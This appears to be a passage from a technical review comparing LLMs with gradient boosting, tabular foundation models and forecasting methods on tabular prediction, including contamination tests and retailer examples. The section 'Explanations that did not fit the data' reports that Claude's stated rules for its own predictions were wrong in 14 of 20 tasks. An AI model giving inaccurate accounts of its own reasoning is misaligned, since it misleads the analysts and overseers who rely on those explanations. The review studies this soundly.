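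*In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) reports a compatible result for predicting numbers. Qwen3 models of 8 to 32 billion parameters were given up to 49 examples of a random function. Their errors were well below those of the nearest-neighbour rule and generally close to those of a Gaussian process given the same examples, which served as an approximate lower bound on error. Performance was about the same with one input column as with four. *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) reports a similar pattern in text classification, where the labels that three LLMs gave from examples in the prompt correlated better with nearest neighbours than with logistic regression.

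On the 11 wider benchmark tables, Garnelo and Czarnecki found no such match. Of the 252 versions of classical methods they compared with Claude, the closest agreed with it on only 64.8% of predictions, and the next 29 agreed on between 64.0% and 64.8%. Since Claude was right about 64% of the time, a perfect classifier would also have agreed with it on about 64% of cases. Any accurate method would therefore reach roughly this level of agreement, so the figures give almost no information about how Claude's errors arise.

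They also tested whether Claude behaves like a classical method that defaults to the most common class more often as columns are added. They replaced a share of each method's predictions with the most common class and let that share depend on the number of columns. Even when they tuned the share to match Claude as closely as possible, agreement rose by at most 0.64 percentage points.

### Explanations that did not fit the data

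An analyst may want to use an LLM's explanation of its predictions as a finding. Garnelo and Czarnecki tested such explanations on the same 20 two-column tasks. Claude received 160 labelled points, predicted the labels of 40 others, and gave the rule it had used, both in words and as a line of code. The researchers then ran the code to draw the boundary the rule implied and compared it by eye with the true pattern.

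| Did the predictions match the true pattern? | Did the stated rule match it? | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 6 |
| Largely | No | 4 |
| No | No | 10 |

The rule Claude stated was wrong in 14 of the 20 tasks. In four of these, shown in the middle row, its predictions were still largely right. The wrong rule could not have produced them, so Claude must have arrived at them in some other way. In the other ten, the predictions were wrong too, and Claude could have been applying a bad rule faithfully. In Anthropic's study of addition, Claude similarly described a school method that it had not used.

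If an LLM outputs the rule that customers leave when a parcel is more than five days late, the retailer can apply it to the 600 labelled rows and count the errors.

### More rows, other names and a different order

Adding training rows normally helps a supervised method much more than it helps an LLM. Liu, Yang and Adomavicius (2025), in *Robustness is Important*, generated data in which the outcome was a weighted sum of ten columns plus a little noise. GPT-4o-mini had an average error of 0.92 with 10 examples in the prompt and 0.93 with 500. Always predicting the mean gave an error of 1.53, and a linear regression fitted to 4,000 rows gave 0.08, which is about as small as the noise allows.

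GPT-4o-mini's error also depended on details of the table that should not matter. Renaming columns from names like "X0" and "X1" to names like "First_Variable" and "Second_Variable" changed the error by 26% with ten examples, and by 82% when the inputs followed a different distribution. Reversing the order of the ten examples changed it by 34%. Neither change affects linear regression. In Llama-3-8B, the first and last examples received more attention than those in the middle, which may explain part of the effect of order.

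Column names can also carry information. Grushina and colleagues found that, with no labelled examples, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.625 when columns had placeholder names and the prompt didn't describe the task, and 0.682 when columns had their real names. The score is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Adding a description of the task brought the total gain to about 0.10. With 64 labelled examples, names and description together added only 0.03. Labelled examples also had diminishing returns. For Qwen3-8B, the first 4 added 0.035, while going from 16 to 64 added 0.021. TabPFN-3 Plus, a network built for tables, rose from 0.696 with 4 examples to 0.845 with 64 and overtook all the LLMs.

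This limits how far the Claude results apply to the retailer, whose columns have meaningful names such as "days late". Real names might have raised Claude's scores, although results from smaller models suggest the gain is small once the prompt contains hundreds of labelled rows.

### How far the results reach

Garnelo and Czarnecki tested the effect of table width on only one model, and used Qwen3 only on the two-column tasks. They acknowledge that future models may not give the same result. Anthropic has since released stronger models, and arithmetic improved between 2025 and mid-2026, so the weakness may not be permanent.

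They also do not report whether Claude could reason at length before answering, and the 60-second limit would have left little time for it. An earlier test suggests that reasoning could matter. In *Large Language Models as Universal Predictors?*, Pavlidis, Perifanis and colleagues (2025) asked several LLMs to predict the response of a servo motor from a table with four input columns. They measured R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the mean. GPT-5 scored −0.21 in its ordinary mode and 0.89 in its reasoning mode, while linear regression scored 0.64 and boosted trees scored 0.95. Reasoning did not help on a diabetes table with ten columns, where GPT-5 scored −0.24 and linear regression scored 0.45.

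In classification, Pavlidis and colleagues found LLMs competitive on three tables of four to six columns. GPT-5 scored 96.7% on the Iris flower data and logistic regression scored 93.3%. On a lupus table, GPT-5 scored 77.8% and logistic regression 88.9%. Both scored 100% on a bankruptcy table. These results are weak evidence that LLMs do better on narrow tables, because Iris is one of the datasets that Claude had memorised, and every bankruptcy score was a multiple of 10 points, which suggests a test set of only about ten companies.

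The two researchers who ran the main study recommend purpose-built tabular models over LLMs, and they have a commercial interest in that conclusion. Garnelo works for Fundamental, which makes a tabular foundation model called Nexus, and both researchers wrote the company's white paper, *Developing Foundation Models for Real-World Tabular Data*. But the study's comparison did not include Nexus. The eight classical methods come from free software, and other researchers could repeat all the experiments for about a thousand dollars.

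In *Why are LLMs missing on Tabular Benchmark Leaderboards?*, Çelik and Purucker of Prior Labs, which makes TabPFN, cite the study as part of the evidence that LLMs are poor at this task, but concede that nobody has exhaustive benchmark results to prove it. They attribute this to the cost of running LLMs on many datasets, the effect of the text format, and the likelihood that LLMs have already seen public tables. They say that LLMs do well with 64 or fewer labelled rows, where knowing what the columns mean matters more than statistical learning. Their company also sells an alternative, so their judgement that a large benchmark isn't worth its cost is not neutral.

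### PHBench: prediction with no training rows

An LLM can also predict from a row without seeing any labelled examples. *PHBench* (Ihlamur, Griffin and Chen, 2026) tested this on 67,292 launches on Product Hunt, a website where companies present new products and visitors vote for them. The task was to predict whether the company would raise a Series A, an early round of venture capital, within 18 months. Only 528 launches (0.78%) were followed by one.

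Three Gemini models received 11 facts about each launch, such as its number of upvotes, product category and daily rank. The prompt used the facts' usual names but left out the product's name and description so that the models could not recognise the company. It gave rounded counts and the 0.78% base rate. The trained models learned from 47,071 labelled launches and used 61 features.

Average precision measures how near the top of a ranking the successes are. For each success, one calculates the share of cases ranked at or above it that were successes, and then averages these shares. If the only two successes are in first and fourth place, average precision is (1/1 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.75. A random ranking scores about the base rate.

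| Method | Validation set (53 successes) | Test set (103 successes) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.008 | |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.022 | not run |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.023 | not run |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.034 | not run |
| Logistic regression | 0.044 | 0.024 |
| Best combination of trained models | 0.126 | 0.037 |

The gap between 0.126 and 0.034 exaggerates the advantage of the trained models. Ihlamur and colleagues chose the combination from 144 configurations based on results on the same 53 successes, and its score dropped to 0.037 on launches not used to choose it. They tried only one prompt format for the LLMs, an imbalance they acknowledge. Two of the Gemini models also had no reasoning budget, and the third had only 128 tokens.

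Logistic regression is a fairer comparison, and its difference from Gemini 3 Flash is uncertain. The 95% interval is 0.017 to 0.074 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.025 to 0.095 for logistic regression. Gemini 3 Flash found six successes among its top 50 launches and logistic regression found five, but logistic regression was ahead further down the list. The LLMs ranked companies several times better than chance without any labelled launches, so they could be useful to someone who has no outcomes yet. These results give no reason to prefer them when thousands of labelled rows are available.

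### What a large table would cost

The LLM has to process the whole training table again for every prompt. Garnelo and Czarnecki estimate the cost for a table of 100,000 rows and 20 numeric columns. At about 8 tokens per value, its 2 million values take up 16 million tokens. At the price they used, $5 per million input tokens, one attempt costs about $80, and 25 attempts, as in their own evaluation, cost about $2,000, excluding the labels, instruction and reply. The prompt would not work anyway, because it is about 16 times longer than the million tokens that Claude could accept.

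The paper's experiments on tables of a few hundred rows took 7,375 queries. Its listed costs for input tokens add up to 941 dollars, although its text gives 836.

The retailer can afford to put its table in the prompt. The 600 training rows each have three numeric inputs and a label, and the 300 test rows each have three inputs, which makes 3,300 values. At 8 tokens per value, that is 26,400 tokens, or about 13 cents. A user with a very large table could send a sample of the rows. The tests with more examples suggest that the LLM would lose little by this, but only because it makes poor use of additional rows, whereas a supervised method can learn from all 100,000 rows.

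### Having the LLM write the predictor instead

The Claude experiments deliberately excluded tools. With code execution, an LLM can fit a logistic regression or boosted trees to the table, so the number of columns no longer limits it in the same way.

*Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (Kumar, Cohen and Cohen, 2026) combines an LLM with supervised learning. The program shows Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 100 labelled rows and asks for one rule, written as a short Python function. Ordinary code then scores the rule on the whole training set and rejects it if it doesn't help. The next round gives more weight to the rows that the rules so far get wrong. The finished set of rules predicts without an LLM, so predictions for new rows take almost no compute.

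On tables with 1,200 training rows, these rules had an error rate of 22.5%, against 23.4% for a classical rule-finding algorithm restricted to samples of the same size. The advantage seems to come from background knowledge, since replacing column and class names with arbitrary labels tended to raise the error. Showing the model 200 or 400 rows at a time instead of 100 made the results 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points worse. Unlike the explanations Claude gave for its own predictions, each of these rules has to work on the data before the program accepts it.

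In *TabFM-Auto* (2026), Fu, Su and colleagues use agents based on Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash to write the code that prepares a table for TabFM, Google's tabular foundation model, which then makes the predictions. Five versions of this system took the top five places on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets. Most of the team work at Google, so they were testing their own product. In one example, an agent used the column names in a table of aerofoil measurements to calculate standard acoustic ratios, and TabFM's prediction error fell from 1.073 to 0.888.

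## Supervised models trained on the same tables

An analyst with labelled rows can train a model on them instead of pasting them into a prompt. Gradient-boosted trees have been the usual choice for more than two decades. In 2026, tabular foundation models, neural networks pretrained on many synthetic tables, beat gradient-boosted trees on most benchmarks of small and medium-sized tables. LLMs tend to be more accurate than either with up to about 16 labelled rows, and less accurate with about 64 or more. LLMs may get part of their advantage on public tables from having memorised the data.

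### How gradient boosting works

A decision tree sorts rows by yes-or-no questions about their columns, such as "was the parcel more than four days late?", and predicts one value for each final group. Gradient boosting adds up many small trees. It starts by predicting the mean for every row, then repeatedly fits a small tree to the remaining errors (the residuals) and adds a fraction of that tree's output to the prediction. In symbols, *F*ᵣ(*x*) = *F*ᵣ₋₁(*x*) + *η* *f*ᵣ(*x*), where *F*ᵣ is the prediction after *r* trees, *f*ᵣ is the newest tree and *η* is the fraction, called the learning rate.

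Suppose the retailer paid compensation of 2, 4, 8 and 10 dollars for parcels that were 1, 3, 6 and 9 days late. Predicting the mean, 6, for every parcel leaves residuals of −4, −2, 2 and 4, whose squares add up to 40. To build the smallest possible tree, which has one split, the algorithm tries each possible split and keeps the one that reduces the squared error most, here between 3 and 6 days. The average residual is −3 for the two parcels below the split and 3 for the two above it. With a learning rate of 0.5, the algorithm adds −1.5 to the first two predictions and 1.5 to the others.

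| Days late | Compensation | First prediction | Residual | Prediction after one tree | New residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | −4 | 4.5 | −2.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | −2 | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 7.5 | 2.5 |

The squared error is now 6.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 6.25 = 13. The second tree uses the same split and reduces it to 6.25. The best split for the third tree separates either the first or the last parcel from the other three.

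A learning rate of 1 would have cut the error from 40 to 4 in one step. Smaller steps usually make the model better at predicting new rows, because no single tree can fit much of the noise in the training data. The analyst picks the learning rate and the number of trees by checking the error on rows not used for training.

For a yes-or-no outcome, the trees' outputs sum to the log-odds, as the terms do in logistic regression, and each residual is the label minus the current predicted probability. A customer who left (label 1) and has a predicted probability of 0.3 has a residual of 0.7. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are free programs that work this way.

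Each split in a tree compares one column with a threshold, so few splits use a useless column and it does little harm, whereas extra columns sharply lowered Claude's accuracy. The trees don't use column names, so renaming "days late" to "X1" leaves every prediction unchanged. They can learn that late parcels annoy customers only from the labelled rows.

### Tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model does most of its learning in advance, whereas boosted trees are trained from scratch on each table. The model's developers generate a very large number of synthetic tables, each with its own rule connecting columns to labels, and train a network to predict some of each table's labels from the rest of the table. Given a new table, the network takes the labelled and unlabelled rows together as input and outputs predictions without changing its weights.

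TabPFN, the best-known tabular foundation model, and an LLM with a table in its prompt both predict without changing their weights, but the LLM reads the table as text, while TabPFN takes in numbers. According to Prior Labs' technical report *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the September 2026 version receives each value both on a standardised scale and as a rank within its column. If the training rows have order values of 35, 48, 75, 80 and 112, then 48 has a rank of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing every order value with its logarithm would leave the ranks unchanged, so a few huge orders can't distort them. The program also averages eight predictions made from differently ordered copies of the table, which reduces the effect of row and column order.

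The first TabPFN handled up to 1,000 rows and 100 columns. TabPFN-3.5 has 220 million parameters and accepts up to a million rows and 6,000 columns. Prior Labs compared it with other methods on TabArena's 51 tables. The Elo rating summarises how often a method beats the others. "Tuned" means the program tried many settings and combined the best models.

| Method | Elo | Seconds to fit 1,000 rows | Seconds to predict 1,000 rows |
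|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5-Thinking | 1910 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1866 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| TabFM (Google) | 1780 | 17.1 | 7.0 |
| LightGBM, tuned | 1404 | 417 | 2.6 |
| XGBoost, tuned | 1352 | 693 | 1.7 |
| LightGBM, default settings | 1178 | 2.0 | 0.1 |

Under the Elo formula used in chess, TabPFN-3.5's 462-point lead over tuned LightGBM corresponds to winning about 93% of comparisons. The order of TabPFN-3.5 and TabFM is less certain because their error margins overlap. The Thinking version of TabPFN-3.5, which uses more computation for each prediction, won 57% of comparisons against the best rival foundation model and 96% against the best method of any other kind. The list does not include TabFM-Auto, in which LLM agents prepare tables for TabFM.

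Prior Labs tested its own product, and its contributors include Nick Erickson and Lennart Purucker, the first two authors of the paper that introduced TabArena. The licence for the freely downloadable weights forbids commercial use, so the retailer would have to pay for TabPFN-3.5, while LightGBM is free.

TabArena's tables suit a random split into training and test rows. *Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) uses two people who work on the same transactions to explain why a random split can mislead. Alice looks for past fraud to investigate, so a random sample of past transactions is a fair test for her. Bob wants to block new fraud as it happens, so he has to train on earlier transactions and test on later ones. A random split would overstate how well his model works. Other applications need a grouped split, in which the test rows come from a hospital or country absent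 from the training rows.

Purucker and colleagues selected 142 tables out of 1,128 to cover such cases and tested 11 models. The foundation models did best on small tables and random splits, while boosted trees and ordinary neural networks did better on grouped splits and tables with more than 100,000 rows. The study used TabPFN-2.6. Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3.5 ranks first overall on the same benchmark, but that tuned neural networks still lead on grouped, temporal and large tables. When tables with more than 100,000 rows are excluded, TabPFN-3.5 matches the best competitors on grouped and temporal splits.

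The retailer wants to predict next month's complaints from last year's, so it is in Bob's position. Its 600 labelled rows are a small enough dataset for either kind of model.

### Accuracy as the number of labels grows

*Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (2026) compares an LLM with trained models on ten public tables. Zhang, Ye and Zha gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna between zero and several hundred labelled rows, with real column names and a description of the task, and trained the other methods on the same rows. Scores are macro-F1 multiplied by 100, which gives rare and common categories equal weight.

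| Labelled rows | GPT-6 Luna | Logistic regression | LightGBM | TabPFN-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5 | | | |
| 4 | 64.9 | 51.8 | 45.3 | 51.5 |
| 16 | 64.5 | 58.6 | 51.8 | 59.5 |
| 64 | 66.2 | 69.2 | 69.1 | 70.8 |
| As many as fit in the prompt (30 to 681) | 69.3 | 72.2 | 76.0 | 77.8 |
| Full training set | | 74.7 | 80.0 | |

GPT-6 Luna's line starts high and is almost flat. The lines for the trained methods start far below it, cross it between 16 and 64 examples, and are still rising at the end. The results for 64 examples cover nine of the ten tables, because one table was too wide for 64 examples to fit. TabPFN-3.5 led LightGBM by 1.8 points at the largest size they shared, which is less than the Elo gap might suggest.

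Zhang and colleagues mainly studied "decision models", which are language models that return a probability for each allowed answer instead of generating text. The best of these, Kev-27B, scored 73.0 when given as many rows as fit in the prompt. It did better than GPT-6 Luna and slightly better than logistic regression, but worse than LightGBM and TabPFN-3.5.

*Is It Still Worth Training a Classical Model* (Ding, 2026) uses a formula to estimate the number of labelled rows at which a trained model's error equals an LLM's. The error of a model trained on *N* labelled rows often follows the curve *aN*⁻ᵇ + *c*, where *c* is the error that remains however many rows there are. An LLM given no labelled rows has a constant error *e*, so the two errors are equal at *N*\* = (*a* / (*e* − *c*))^(1/*b*).

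For example, suppose *a* = 1, *b* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.10. If the LLM's error is 0.20, the trained model matches it at (1 / 0.10)² = 100 rows. If the LLM's error is 0.15, the crossover is at (1 / 0.05)² = 400 rows. If it is 0.10 or less, the trained model never matches it. A modest improvement in the LLM can therefore greatly increase the number of rows the trained model needs.

In Ding's study, 126 students each tested GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1 mini on three of 18 business tables, using eight combinations of model and prompt. To favour the LLM, Ding compared each trained model with the combination that did best on that table. The trained model overtook the LLM using no more than the available labels in 86% of the 70 pairings of a table with a classical method, and in 40% it was already ahead at the smallest training size. When the crossover fell between the smallest size and the full training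 set, its median was 5.9% of the training set. Gradient boosting overtook the LLM on every table except a synthetic one about employee attrition, where the projected crossover was at 1.7 times the available rows.

Both LLMs were small and inexpensive 2025 models, so current ones would probably reach those crossovers at higher row counts. GPT-6 Luna, a late-2026 model, had still fallen behind by the time 64 rows were available. Ding also measured how errors fell as the number of examples in the prompt rose from 1 to 20, and found a median exponent of 0.019, against about 0.5 for training. Quadrupling the number of rows halves the reducible part of the error at an exponent of 0.5, but cuts it by less than 3% at 0.019.

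### Fine-tuning with few labels

Fine-tuning uses labeled rows to update the LLM's weights instead of placing them in the prompt. TabLLM (Hegselmann et al., 2023) turned each row into sentences such as "The age is 42" and fine-tuned a language model on a handful of labeled rows. Its results became the standard evidence that LLMs can compete with boosted trees when labels are very scarce.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) re-ran TabLLM and proposed a successor, BoostLLM, which applies boosting to language models instead of trees. BoostLLM trains a sequence of adapters (small sets of extra weights), each of which corrects the errors left by the earlier ones. It also trains XGBoost on the same rows and adds each row's path through those trees to the prompt, in words such as "age over 30 and income under 50,000". The scores below are average precision, multiplied by 100 and averaged over nine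 public tables. Both language-model methods use Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters.

| Labelled rows | XGBoost | TabLLM | BoostLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 57.9 | 60.0 | 59.9 |
| 8 | 59.9 | 62.1 | 63.0 |
| 16 | 65.5 | 63.2 | 68.2 |
| 64 | 75.4 | 71.7 | 77.0 |
| 256 | 81.3 | 75.7 | 82.2 |
| All (six tables) | 83.0 | 77.6 | 83.0 |

XGBoost overtook TabLLM between 8 and 16 labeled examples. BoostLLM led XGBoost by 2.7 points at 16 examples and 0.9 at 256, and the two tied on the full training sets.

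Most of BoostLLM's gain over TabLLM came from boosting. With 128 labels, boosting raised TabLLM's score from 74.8 to 78.8, while averaging five separately trained copies raised it only to 76.1. The tree paths and the way BoostLLM combines them with the row added the last 0.9 points. XGBoost scored 78.5.

BoostLLM needs a trained XGBoost model before it starts, so it extends the trees rather than replacing them. Wang and colleagues did not compare it with a tabular foundation model, the strongest competitor at these sizes.

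### What names and text contribute

An LLM can do well with few labels because the column names connect a row to what it learned in pretraining. Zhang and colleagues tested this by removing the names and sending only the values. With no labelled rows, GPT-6 Luna's score dropped from 62.5 to 49.4, and to 46.2 when they attached the names to the wrong columns. The 13-point drop from removing the names was larger than GPT-6 Luna's gain from all the labelled rows that fitted in its prompt.

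Because an LLM reads a table as text, its decisions also depend on how the table is written. Shuffling the columns changed 20.1% of GPT-6 Luna's decisions, though sending an identical request twice changed 13.3%. The other language models changed 5% or less of their decisions on repeated requests and between 15% and 20% when the columns were shuffled. Average scores changed little, because about as many wrong answers became right as the reverse, but the decision on an individual customer's application could still change.

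LLMs have their clearest advantage on tables with free text. Grushina and colleagues tested eight industrial tables that combined ordinary columns with written fields, such as product reviews and job descriptions. Given only the text and no labels, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.687 on their ranking measure, where 0.5 is chance. With 16 labels, TabPFN-3 Plus scored 0.539 and CatBoost scored 0.543 on the same text. CatBoost scored 0.578 with all the columns. The retailer's complaints are this kind of data, so an LLM that reads the complaint text is a sensible first choice until the retailer has collected labels.

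On the ordinary tables, GPT-4o-mini without labels came close to TabPFN-3 Plus with 16 labels. The study reports their scores inconsistently, as 0.722 and 0.732 in one table but 0.712 and 0.753 in the text.

Grushina and colleagues also tested whether written decision rules could replace labels. Given the rules and a description of the task, Qwen3-14B scored 0.862 with no labels, while TabPFN-3 Plus scored 0.719 with 16 labels. However, the same LLM had generated both the data and the rules, so the rules were bound to fit the data, which might not be true of a retailer's own rules of thumb.

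### Testing for memorised tables

Researchers often test on the same few public tables. These tables also appear in many tutorials, so a language model has probably seen them in training and may recall the answers. Bordt and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could reproduce the entire Iris and Wine tables. Accuracy dropped by 6 percentage points when the researchers altered tables enough to disrupt recall.

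Garnelo and Czarnecki designed a probe that does not require access to the training text. For Iris, which has three species of flower, they put labeled rows for two species in the prompt and asked about flowers of the third. A method that learns only from the prompt can answer only with the two labels given there, so it gets every flower wrong. All eight classical methods scored zero. Claude Opus 4.6 recovered the missing labels almost perfectly on Iris and a breast cancer table, and to a large extent on the bank and wine tables. They dropped all four tables from their main comparison.

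They conclude that the correct answers can only come from prior knowledge of the data. But for some tables, if every row in the prompt has the label 0 or 1 and the new rows look different from all of them, a model might guess that the missing label is 2. Such a guess would be easier in Iris and the breast cancer table, where the classes are fairly easy to tell apart. Giving the classes arbitrary names would help to separate recall from guessing.

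Ding ran a different test, replacing exact values with readable ranges, such as the tenth of the column a value falls in. A model trained on the ranges kept its accuracy, so the ranges still contained the necessary information, but the LLM's advantage collapsed. Hiding the column names had weaker and less consistent effects. Memorisation would make an LLM depend on exact values, but Ding does not claim to have shown memorisation, since the LLM may also have learned what a particular blood pressure means.

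Silvestri and colleagues (2025) also looked for latent knowledge of public tables in LLMs. Grushina and colleagues summarise the study as finding that LLMs may retain such knowledge when the column names are meaningful and the values can be interpreted. Every test of this kind has difficulty separating recall from general knowledge, because the same names and values could prompt either.

A model cannot have seen tables in training that were published after its training data ends. Grushina and colleagues collected eight such tables, all from after October 2024. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.731 on 24 established tables and 0.664 on the new ones. TabPFN-3 Plus, which learned from synthetic tables, also fell, from 0.736 to 0.693, so most of the LLM's decline probably reflects harder tables. A separate test of whether a model could recognise a table and fill in its cells marked 2 of the 24 established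 tables as likely leaks.

### What Tabula-8B had learned

Contamination had a larger effect on Tabula-8B, a 2024 model that Gardner and colleagues built by training Llama 3 8B on about 4 million tables from the web. They reported that with a few labelled examples it was 5 to 15 percentage points more accurate than XGBoost and TabPFN. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (Gorla and Puduppully, 2026) re-examined it on 165 of the original 329 test tables.

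The first baseline for Tabula-8B was always guessing the most common class. The model's median gain over that baseline was 2.5 points for yes-or-no outcomes, −0.3 points for outcomes with several categories, and 32.6 points when it had to predict which quarter of the range a number fell into. On 65 of the 165 tables, Tabula-8B did no better than the baseline.

They then searched its training data for the tables with the highest scores. Eight of the top ten showed some form of contamination.

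- All 753 rows of a table on women's employment were in the training data, with their labels. The column for the number of older children had the name "kids618" in one copy and "k618" in the other, so a search for identical tables would have missed the match.
- Test rows from a Bitcoin price table appeared in up to four places, always with the closing price that Tabula-8B had to predict. The task was easy in any case, because one of the input columns was an adjusted closing price that was usually almost the same.
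- A table of exercise sessions had no matching rows, but the task was to name the day of the week from the date. One date and its day appeared together 844 times in unrelated tables, such as one on transit delays in Toronto.

To measure what training on tables had added, Gorla and Puduppully fine-tuned the same Llama model on 50,000 general instructions that contained no tables. On 119 classification tables, the original Llama averaged 47.7% accuracy, the instruction-tuned version 58.6% and Tabula-8B 63.5%. Instruction tuning without tables therefore achieved about two-thirds of Tabula-8B's improvement over the original Llama.

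For the tasks with number ranges, the instruction-tuned version also received 10,000 examples of the answer format. Tabula-8B still did much better on 12 stock and financial tables, where it beat always guessing the most common class by 66.1 points, compared with 48.2 for the instruction-tuned version. On the other 14 tables, their margins were nearly equal, at 6.5 and 6.7 points.

The researchers searched only for the tables with the best scores, so their results show that contamination is present but not how common it is across the benchmark. They also studied only one model. The results undermine the claim that training on web tables taught a language model to predict from tables in general.

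The evidence that LLMs have an advantage on free text and without labels is stronger. The no-label results also hold on tables newer than the models' training data. The results for GPT-6 Luna and BoostLLM with 4 to 16 labels are less certain because they come from public tables, which the models may have seen in training.

### Medical and credit tables

Medical and credit data often have one very common outcome, so high raw accuracy can mean little. Tabula-8B was right about 94.9% of the patients in a stroke table, the same accuracy as predicting that nobody has a stroke. On a bank loan table, it scored 87.7%, while always guessing the most common outcome scored 91.9%. Gorla and Puduppully recommend reporting the accuracy of this constant guess next to every result, together with a chance-corrected measure such as Cohen's kappa, which for Tabula-8B was 0 on the stroke table and 0.105 on the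 loan table.

Ding's tables include heart disease, diabetes, German credit applications and credit card default. Each had enough labels for gradient boosting to overtake the best GPT-4.1 configuration. The public versions of these tables are old and widely copied, so the LLMs may have memorised some of them, which would have biased the comparison in their favour.

A doctor or lender may also need a reason for each prediction. For a trained model, an analyst can compute feature attributions, which divide a prediction among the columns according to how much each changes the output. An attribution might show that a high debt raised the predicted chance of default from 10% to 25%. An LLM's written reason does not come from such a measurement, and Garnelo and Czarnecki found that Claude sometimes stated rules that its own predictions did not follow. If an LLM gives debt as the reason for refusing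 a loan, the lender can change the debt, resubmit the application several times, and see whether the answer changes. Agreement with a trained model's attributions would be weaker evidence that the LLM relied on debt, because two models can reach the same prediction from different columns.

### A fine-tuned language model at Visa

The strongest result in favour of a language model comes from private data on card payments. Dou, Jain and colleagues (*VRLLM*, 2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, on billions of labelled transactions at Visa. They turned each transaction into a text of 600 to 1,300 tokens and trained the model to produce 0 or 1 as the next token. A new transaction's score is the model's probability for the token 1 divided by the combined probability for 0 and 1. They tested the model on later transactions than those used for training.

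Visa measures recall at a fixed false-positive rate. It sets the alarm threshold to flag a certain small share of negative transactions, then measures the share of positive ones flagged. Visa does not disclose that rate or what counts as a positive transaction.

| Method | Positive transactions caught |
|---|---|
| Frontier LLMs, prompted without examples | 0.0% |
| TabPFN-3, with 800,000 transactions as context | 3.2% |
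| XGBoost | 6.5% |
| LightGBM | 8.1% |
| DCNv2, a neural network for tables | 11.8% |
| Visa's production model | 37.5% |
| VRLLM | 38.3% |
| Production model and VRLLM combined | 45.9% |

The large gap between VRLLM and XGBoost is partly due to how Dou and colleagues prepared the data. The transactions involve more than 50 million merchants. VRLLM received each merchant's name as text, so it could relate a new merchant to others with similar names. XGBoost received an arbitrary number for each merchant and treated it as a quantity, so a split could only separate merchants numbered below some value from the rest. Analysts often replace such codes with something more informative, such as each merchant's past rate of positive transactions, but Dou and colleagues did not.

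Visa's production model, a neural network trained on the same labelled data, is a better comparison. VRLLM beat it by only 0.8 points, and by 0.1 on a measure that covers all thresholds. Combining the two models improved on the production model by more than 8 points, which matters more in practice because it shows that they catch different transactions. Outsiders cannot repeat the test because Visa has released neither the data nor the model.

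VRLLM's success comes from billions of labels, whereas the retailer has 600. This makes VRLLM a supervised method that uses a language model. Neither contamination nor prompting can explain its result, since the transactions are private and the frontier LLMs caught none of the positive transactions without training. However, those LLMs were tested on only 10,000 transactions, fewer than the other models.

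## Forecasting time series

A time series is a set of measurements in time order, such as the retailer's weekly complaint counts, and forecasting means predicting its next values. LLMs that receive only the past values forecast worse than models pretrained on time series, and over longer horizons these LLMs can do worse than repeating last season's values. LLMs do better when the forecast depends on other information about the future, such as notice of a courier strike. Tests on past events often overstate LLMs' accuracy, because the LLMs' training text may describe the outcome.

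### Classical forecasts

The seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from one season earlier. If the retailer had 180 complaints in the first week of last January, the forecast for the first week of this January is 180.

ARIMA models predict the next value from a weighted sum of recent values and recent forecast errors, often after replacing the values with week-to-week changes to remove a trend. A simple version for the retailer might be 46 + 0.6 × last week's complaints. After a week with 120 complaints, it forecasts 118 for the next week and 116.8 for the following week, and later forecasts gradually approach the long-run average of 115. Auto-ARIMA programs choose the number of terms and fit the weights automatically.

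### Writing the series as text

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters*, treat forecasting as continuing a text. Their program rescales the series, drops the decimal points and puts a comma between time steps. For GPT-3 it also puts spaces between digits, so that each digit becomes one token. Without the rescaling, weekly counts of 112, 98, 131 and 120 become "1 1 2 , 9 8 , 1 3 1 , 1 2 0 ,". LLaMA-2 already uses one token per digit, and adding spaces made its forecasts worse.

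The LLM continues this text about 20 times, and the program takes the median at each time step. If five continuations give 109, 115, 118, 124 and 160 for next week, the forecast is 118. The mean would be about 125 because of the outlier, 160. The spread of the continuations indicates how uncertain the forecast is.

With GPT-3 or LLaMA-2 70B, the method ranked first or second on each of three collections of benchmark series, ahead of many methods trained on those series. GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3, although it is the better general model. Gruver and colleagues attribute this to the way GPT-4 splits numbers into tokens and to its poorer estimates of uncertainty, which probably result from training on human preferences.

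### A language model inside a forecasting network

The other approach gives the language model the series as numbers instead of text. A program might take the last 512 values, standardise them and cut them into 16 patches of 32 values. A small trainable layer turns each patch into a list of numbers as long as the lists the language model uses for words. These pass through the language model's layers, and a trainable output layer converts the result into a forecast of, say, the next 96 values. Training fits the input and output layers to the series and leaves most or all of the language model's weights unchanged. Researchers hoped that a network trained on the order of words would also handle the order of measurements well.

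Time-LLM, which uses LLaMA, is one of the best-known forecasters of this kind. Rezaee places it at level 7, where a separate component encodes the data. This implies that removing the language model should do little harm to the forecasts.

### The ablation by Tan and colleagues

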